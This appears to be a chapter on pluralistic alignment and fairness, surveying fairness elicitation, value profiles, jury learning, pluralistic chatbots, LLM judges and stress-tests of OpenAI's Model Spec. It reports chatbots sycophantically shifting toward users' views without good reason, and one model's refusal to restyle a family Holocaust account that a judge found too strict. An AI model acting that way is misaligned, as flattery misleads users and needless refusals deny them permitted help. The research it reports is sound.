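Collecting people's mappings for a machine to use can be hard, because many people can't explain their own conception of fairness. But they can often say whether a particular person was treated unfairly. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) therefore ask people to compare individuals. For two loan applicants, Alice and Bob, a participant can answer that the program should treat them alike, that Alice should do at least as well as Bob, that the reverse holds, or that fairness requires nothing in particular.

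Suppose 60 percent of participants say that Alice should do at least as well as Bob, but the program gives Bob an 80 percent chance of a loan and Alice a 50 percent chance. If the designer permits a gap of up to γ, say ten percentage points, this 30-point gap is 20 points too large. The program multiplies those 20 points by the 60 percent of participants who objected to such a gap, which gives 12 points. It does the same for every pair that participants considered and must keep the average below a second limit, η. Within these limits, it predicts who will repay as accurately as it can.

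If some participants say that Alice should do at least as well as Bob and others say the reverse, the method can satisfy both groups by treating Alice and Bob equally. A program that gave every applicant the same chance of a loan would satisfy every possible comparison, but it would not help predict who will repay. Disagreement among participants therefore reduces accuracy, and the designer decides how much accuracy to give up by setting γ and η.

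A program could also satisfy every comparison by refusing everybody. Jung and colleagues accept this because they think fairness concerns how people do relative to one another. They mention the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said that the police at a campus protest had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, since they hit him without provocation but did the same to everyone else. Someone who thinks fairness also requires giving people what they are due cannot express that view with the four answers.

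Jung and colleagues tried the method with 43 people, using the COMPAS data. The participants' conceptions of fairness varied widely, and so did the amount of accuracy a model would lose by satisfying them. Most of the conflict with accuracy came from a small fraction of the pairs they compared. A designer could ask the participants for their reasons on those pairs before sacrificing accuracy or overruling anyone.

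A newer method tries to put a person's mapping into words. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model then used the description to predict the person's other ratings. On the four largest of the six datasets, the descriptions kept over 70 percent of the improvement in prediction that the past ratings themselves gave over knowing nothing about the person. Demographic facts usually helped little, except on a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation helped a lot.

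In PluriHarms, written summaries gave less than half as much improvement as ratings. The two studies used different data and error measures, so their results don't conflict, but they suggest that the quality of a profile depends on the task and the method.

The main advantage of a written profile is that its subject can read it. R2, the food charity participant who preferred his own principles to a model that predicted him better, could have crossed out a sentence he disagreed with. A list of numerical weights is much harder to correct. But a plausible description may be wrong. If someone rates everything high because of how they use the scale, the model might describe them as deeply concerned about harm.

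Profiles can also show whether people fall into a few groups. The researchers replaced individual profiles with a small number of shared ones. For ratings of toxic chatbot conversations, two shared profiles kept 60 percent of the useful information about raters, and eight did about as well as individual profiles. The results for political opinions were similar. Shared profiles kept much less for hate speech and for moral judgments about everyday situations. The researchers can't tell whether their method missed the right groups or whether people's disagreements on these topics are too varied to sort into a few groups. If the disagreements are too varied, a designer who offers three or four ready-made settings will serve many users badly.

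### Choosing a jury

Once a program can predict individual raters' judgments, a developer can decide whose predicted judgments should count. Gordon and colleagues proposed this method, called "jury learning", in 2022. The developer collects ratings from many people, along with some information about them, and trains a model to predict how each person would rate a new item. The developer then decides how many seats each group should have on a jury. The program draws jurors to fill the seats, predicts their ratings and combines them. It can repeat this many times so that the result doesn't depend on a single draw.

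The jury for the joke had three seats for minority members and two for others. There are four ways to choose three of the four minority members and ten ways to choose two of the other five raters, so 40 juries are possible, and 22 of them would vote to call the joke harmful. Every possible jury would call it harmful if the developer seated all four minority members and one other rater, and harmless if only one of the five seats went to a minority member.

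The method makes the developer state openly whose views count, unlike a majority vote among whoever signed up. But it doesn't tell the developer how to divide the jury seats. Depending on their conception of a fair jury, one person might give seats in proportion to the population, while another might give most of them to the people a message could hurt.

Reserving jury seats for demographic groups can also provide less representation than it appears to. Rastogi and colleagues found that most of the disagreement over pictures was between people in the same group, so reserving a seat for a young Black woman does little to determine how that juror will vote. A developer who wants a particular outlook on the jury would do better to choose jurors by their past ratings or value profiles.

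A predicted jury also lacks the discussion that real juries have. A real juror might change her mind after hearing why the joke frightened someone. The program can only predict what she would have said before that conversation.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, also suggest using juries to test AI systems. Such a test would model different people separately and use their predicted ratings to score a system's answers. The test's designers would face the same choice about how to allocate the jury's seats.

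### Showing a range, following a choice, matching a population

If a user asks whether a joke is harmful, a chatbot could explain why people disagree instead of only giving a verdict. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues describe three ways a chatbot can be pluralistic.

Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. If asked about the joke, a chatbot of this kind would explain why some people find it harmless teasing and why others think it encourages contempt for the minority.

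The researchers count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would accept it, though a designer may add restrictions such as safety. A view can therefore count as reasonable just because it is popular, even if few of its supporters have thought about it carefully. The researchers also warn of false balance, where a chatbot presents a fringe view as the equal of a well-supported one, and suggest stating how much support each answer has. A range of answers doesn't help a program that has to act, such as the messaging app, which must either show the warning or not.

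Steerable pluralism means the system can answer from whatever perspective someone chooses, such as a school of philosophy, a culture or a value. The setting for each user in the joke example works this way. Designers have to decide which perspectives to allow, since few would offer a setting that approves of hate speech. A broad label can also produce a stereotype. If a user asks how Catholics would judge the joke, the system may invent a single Catholic view, although Catholics disagree among themselves.

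A system with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as some population does. If the nine raters were the population, the chatbot would call the joke harmful in four conversations out of nine. This is useful for predicting survey results, but it is a strange way to give advice or make decisions, because two users could ask the same question and get opposite answers by chance. The method also reproduces prejudices in proportion to how common they are, and someone has to choose the population. Sorensen and colleagues reported early evidence that the usual methods of training chatbots on human preferences make them match populations less well. They argue that these methods fit an average preference and treat variation around it as noise.

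*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, by Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), describes a program that reads a written account of a dilemma and gives each of three moral theories a share, with the shares adding up to one. The theories are consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, deontology, which judges them by duties and rights, and virtue ethics, which looks to character. The program's best classification accuracy on 450 cases was 88.89 percent. This measures how well it identifies the theory that the labels assign to a case, not whether it reaches the right moral verdict. The shares also don't measure how permissible an act is, and Aijaz and colleagues note that a designer or user would still have to select a theory to get a final verdict.

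### Agreeing with everybody

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a chatbot can appear pluralistic when researchers add up its answers, even though no user ever hears an opinion different from their own. Suppose each of the nine raters tells a chatbot what they think of the joke, and it agrees with all of them. It has called the joke harmless five times and harmful four times, which exactly matches the split among the raters, but each rater has only heard their own view repeated.

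Chatbots tend to agree with users, partly because people often prefer answers that agree with them and developers train on those preferences. This differs from steerable pluralism, where a user deliberately asks for a perspective. Someone who mentions an opinion while asking for advice may want to know what is wrong with that opinion.

Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want a chatbot discussing a contested value to say that its view is one of several, point out where the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only in response to a reason. The chatbot has a reason to reconsider if the user replies that the joke's target wrote it about himself, but not if the user just repeats the claim more angrily. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to shift towards the user's view, often without a good basis.

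Newer models may do better. The researchers also acknowledge that their test depends on a judgment about what counts as a good reason, which again raises the question of whose standards to use. But their point about adding up answers doesn't depend on the test. Developers who want to know whether a chatbot exposes people to disagreement need to examine individual conversations.

### Why a personal setting can't decide a loan

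For some decisions, a system can follow each user's mapping, and nobody needs to settle whose is best. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants a phone that blocks nude images. If the phone followed the average opinion of everyone who owns that model, it would override this person's judgment about a matter that is mostly their own business. The economist Amartya Sen turned a similar idea into a formal condition on group decisions, which requires that each person have the final say on some private matters.

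The warning over the joke is similar to this case. One reader can keep the warning on while another switches it off, and neither choice changes what the other sees.

Now suppose Farah and Omar both apply to a bank that has money for one more loan. Farah is more likely to repay, but Omar comes from a neighbourhood where banks refused to lend for decades. Farah thinks a fair bank lends to whoever is most likely to repay, and Omar thinks it should make up for past exclusion. The bank can't follow both rules with only one loan to give. If it let applicants choose their own rule, nearly everyone would choose one that approved them. If it let the loan officer choose, the officer would be imposing one conception of fairness on Farah and Omar. Even if the bank could make unlimited loans, the people whose savings it lends out would have a stake in which rule it used.

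LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks the general question of whose goals and values an aligned system serves. A system's builders, its operators and the people it affects are often different groups. A system can be transparent and work almost perfectly, yet still serve one of these groups at the expense of another. At the bank, the user is the loan officer, so a system that faithfully follows its user's values may give the applicants no say.

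The boundary between private and shared decisions is not always clear. If the joke included its target's home address, hiding it from some readers would not protect him, because the others could still go to his home. People also care about what others see, and Sen proved that letting each person decide what they see themselves can then lead to a result that everyone likes less than another, even with only two people. Suppose that Dora, Eli or nobody will read a violent story. Dora would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than let Eli be corrupted by it. Eli would most like Dora to read it, because he thinks it would do her good, and would next prefer to read it himself. If each has the final say over their own reading, Dora chooses nobody over herself, and Eli chooses himself over nobody. So Eli reads the story, although both would have preferred Dora to read it.

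One response is that people's wishes about what others read should not count. This is reasonable, but it is a moral judgment about which preferences matter, and the designer of a system with personal settings has to make that judgment or a similar one.

Giving one person the final say can also make sense in shared systems when that person has a suitable role. Baum and Slavkovik mention a doctor's judgment about which patients to treat first, and a veto for someone who represents the people affected. Unlike a user who happens to have access to the settings, the doctor has authority that comes from training and responsibility, and patients can hold the doctor to account.

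### Choosing from an approved set

*Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, 2026) proposes an arrangement that falls between one fixed rule and complete freedom of choice. Its example is a guide robot that can help only one person at a time in a busy passage between a railway station and a shopping centre. Reasonable people disagree about whether the robot should first help the most urgent case, the first person in the queue or the most vulnerable person.

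The organisation that runs the robot approves a short list of rules, such as "urgent needs first" and "queue order", and excludes discriminatory ones. Authorised staff then choose one rule from the list for a set period, such as a shift. Anyone the robot asks to wait can challenge that decision.

Suppose staff have chosen the rule "urgent needs first". A tourist asks for directions just before a distressed person reports a lost wallet. The robot helps the distressed person first, tells the tourist which rule it is following and says it will return. If the tourist objects, the robot explains the decision and can call a member of staff, but the tourist can't change the rule. The robot records the rule, the delay and any complaint so that the organisation can review them.

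Travellers therefore don't choose the rule themselves, even from the approved list. Ng worries that people in a hurry would fight over an open settings panel, or that those who shouted loudest would win. Limiting who can change the rule, and how often, also makes it harder for staff to switch rules when a favoured person arrives. Such limits matter even more at a bank, where an officer with several approved rules could look at an application and then pick the rule that gives the answer they want.

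The food charity could use the same arrangement. Its board could allow a week of waiting to count as much as two, six or any number of percentage points of poverty in between, and exclude a rule that favours the director's friends. The dispatchers could choose a figure from that range for each season and publish it, and a pantry that received nothing could ask for an explanation or a review. This would fit the view that fairness leaves the exact figure open but rules out some choices.

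Ng hasn't tested the proposal with users, and lists several ways it could fail. People may not understand which rule is active, may be unable to use the complaint button, or may not bother because they expect nothing to change. If most complaints come from confident people with time to spare, the robot could serve them better than others. Ng therefore wants researchers to check who complains and whether complaints lead the organisation to revise its list.

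People also can't raise every objection by complaining about one decision. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, objected to profiling welfare applicants at all. People need some way to challenge the list and the system itself, and Ng's proposal leaves this mostly to the organisation in charge.

### Scoring a system when several ratings are reasonable

Companies increasingly use one language model, called a judge, to rate the answers of another. They usually test the judge by comparing its ratings with people's. This is difficult when a person thinks more than one rating would be reasonable.

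Suppose the company asks its nine raters only whether the joke is harmful, yes or no, and four say yes and five say no. It then asks them to mark every answer they consider reasonable. If three of the five who said no also accept yes, seven of the nine raters consider "harmful" a reasonable answer. If none of the five do, only four raters consider it reasonable. The original answers are the same in both cases, but an app that adds a warning whenever at least two thirds of raters consider "harmful" reasonable should add one only in the first case.

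Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove that under their model of how people choose, nobody can recover the full sets of acceptable answers from single choices unless the instructions say what to do when several answers seem reasonable. People and language models may also choose differently among the answers they find reasonable. When language models judged whether summaries were fluent, the probability that a model answering no would also have accepted yes ranged from 0.1 for one model to 0.53 for another.

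Guerdan and colleagues then tested how much this matters for choosing a judge, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The usual method selects the judge that agrees most with people's single choices, and that judge could perform up to 31 percent worse than the one selected by their method. In an earlier version of the analysis, with eight models, the judge that was best at deciding which comments were toxic ranked second to last under the usual method.

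These figures depend on how often people would have accepted another answer. The researchers had to simulate this because the existing datasets contained only people's single choices, and they based the range on how the models behaved. If people rarely see two answers as reasonable, the usual method does less damage. A company can check how often they do by asking people, on a sample of items, for both their single choice and all the answers they find reasonable. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to get most of the benefit.

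Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the problem where possible by adding an option such as "maybe" and telling raters exactly when to use it. Where this isn't possible, they suggest collecting all the answers each rater finds reasonable and letting the people who use the judge decide how to treat borderline cases. A children's app might treat all borderline messages as harmful, while a political debate forum might allow them.

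The researchers describe these ratings as "reasonable" or "correct", but raters who accept both answers are evidence only for the first word.

### One set of rules, several readings

An organisation could instead write its principles down and have every model follow the same text. OpenAI has done this in its Model Spec, a long public document on how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested whether three models would apply the Model Spec the same way. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text and asked each model whether each of 5,000 answers complied with it.

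| | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers that Claude 4 Sonnet flagged as a problem | 48.1% |
| Answers that o3 flagged | 35.5% |
| Answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged | 36.5% |
| Agreement between Claude and o3 | 67.5% |
| Agreement between Claude and Gemini | 72.4% |
| Agreement between o3 and Gemini | 76.8% |

Two judges who flagged answers at random, at the same rates as Claude and o3, would agree on about half the answers. Agreement among the three models was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

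Claude flagged more answers than the others, which explains some of the gap, but it was not stricter in every case. When a user asked for a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, a model supplied one. Claude objected that leaving out established theories was inaccurate, while o3 replied that everything in the curriculum was true. When another user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis, a model refused. Claude found the refusal too strict because the family owned the text, while Gemini answered that a conscientious assistant could push back. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the principles, not from carelessness.

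In one of their examples, a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One OpenAI model's answer focused on social equity and another's focused on the market. The judges found that both answers broke the rules that a model should be objective and have no agenda. But people who disagree about fair prices may also disagree about which answer would be objective, so these rules don't give the models a neutral position.

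The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice, and sent them to twelve models from four companies. On more than 70,000 of them, the models' answers differed widely. Such disagreement was a useful warning sign. Among requests on which OpenAI's own models disagreed most, the judges found fault with all five models' answers 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent where the models disagreed least. Often two principles conflicted, so any answer would break one of them. The researchers had looked for hard cases, so these figures don't describe ordinary requests.

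*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when a document leaves such conflicts open, the annotators and training programs that rank a model's answers have a lot of discretion in settling them. An annotator who prefers caution can then shape what the model treats as harmful without anyone approving that choice.

Zhang and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and more examples. These would help where the document's writers intended one reading but failed to express it. In other cases, the writers may want to allow several readings. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon from household items, all of OpenAI's models refused, but some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges found that every answer complied. The researchers treat this as a lack of detail in the document, because the fuller answers were more helpful. On a contested question about fairness, the writers might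 have intended to permit several answers, which could be acceptable as long as they had considered which ones to permit.

An approved list of rules has the same difficulty, because somebody has to interpret each rule. The station's staff might choose "urgent needs first" for their robot and tell every traveller about it. One model could still send the robot to the person with the lost wallet, and another to a tourist whose train leaves in three minutes.
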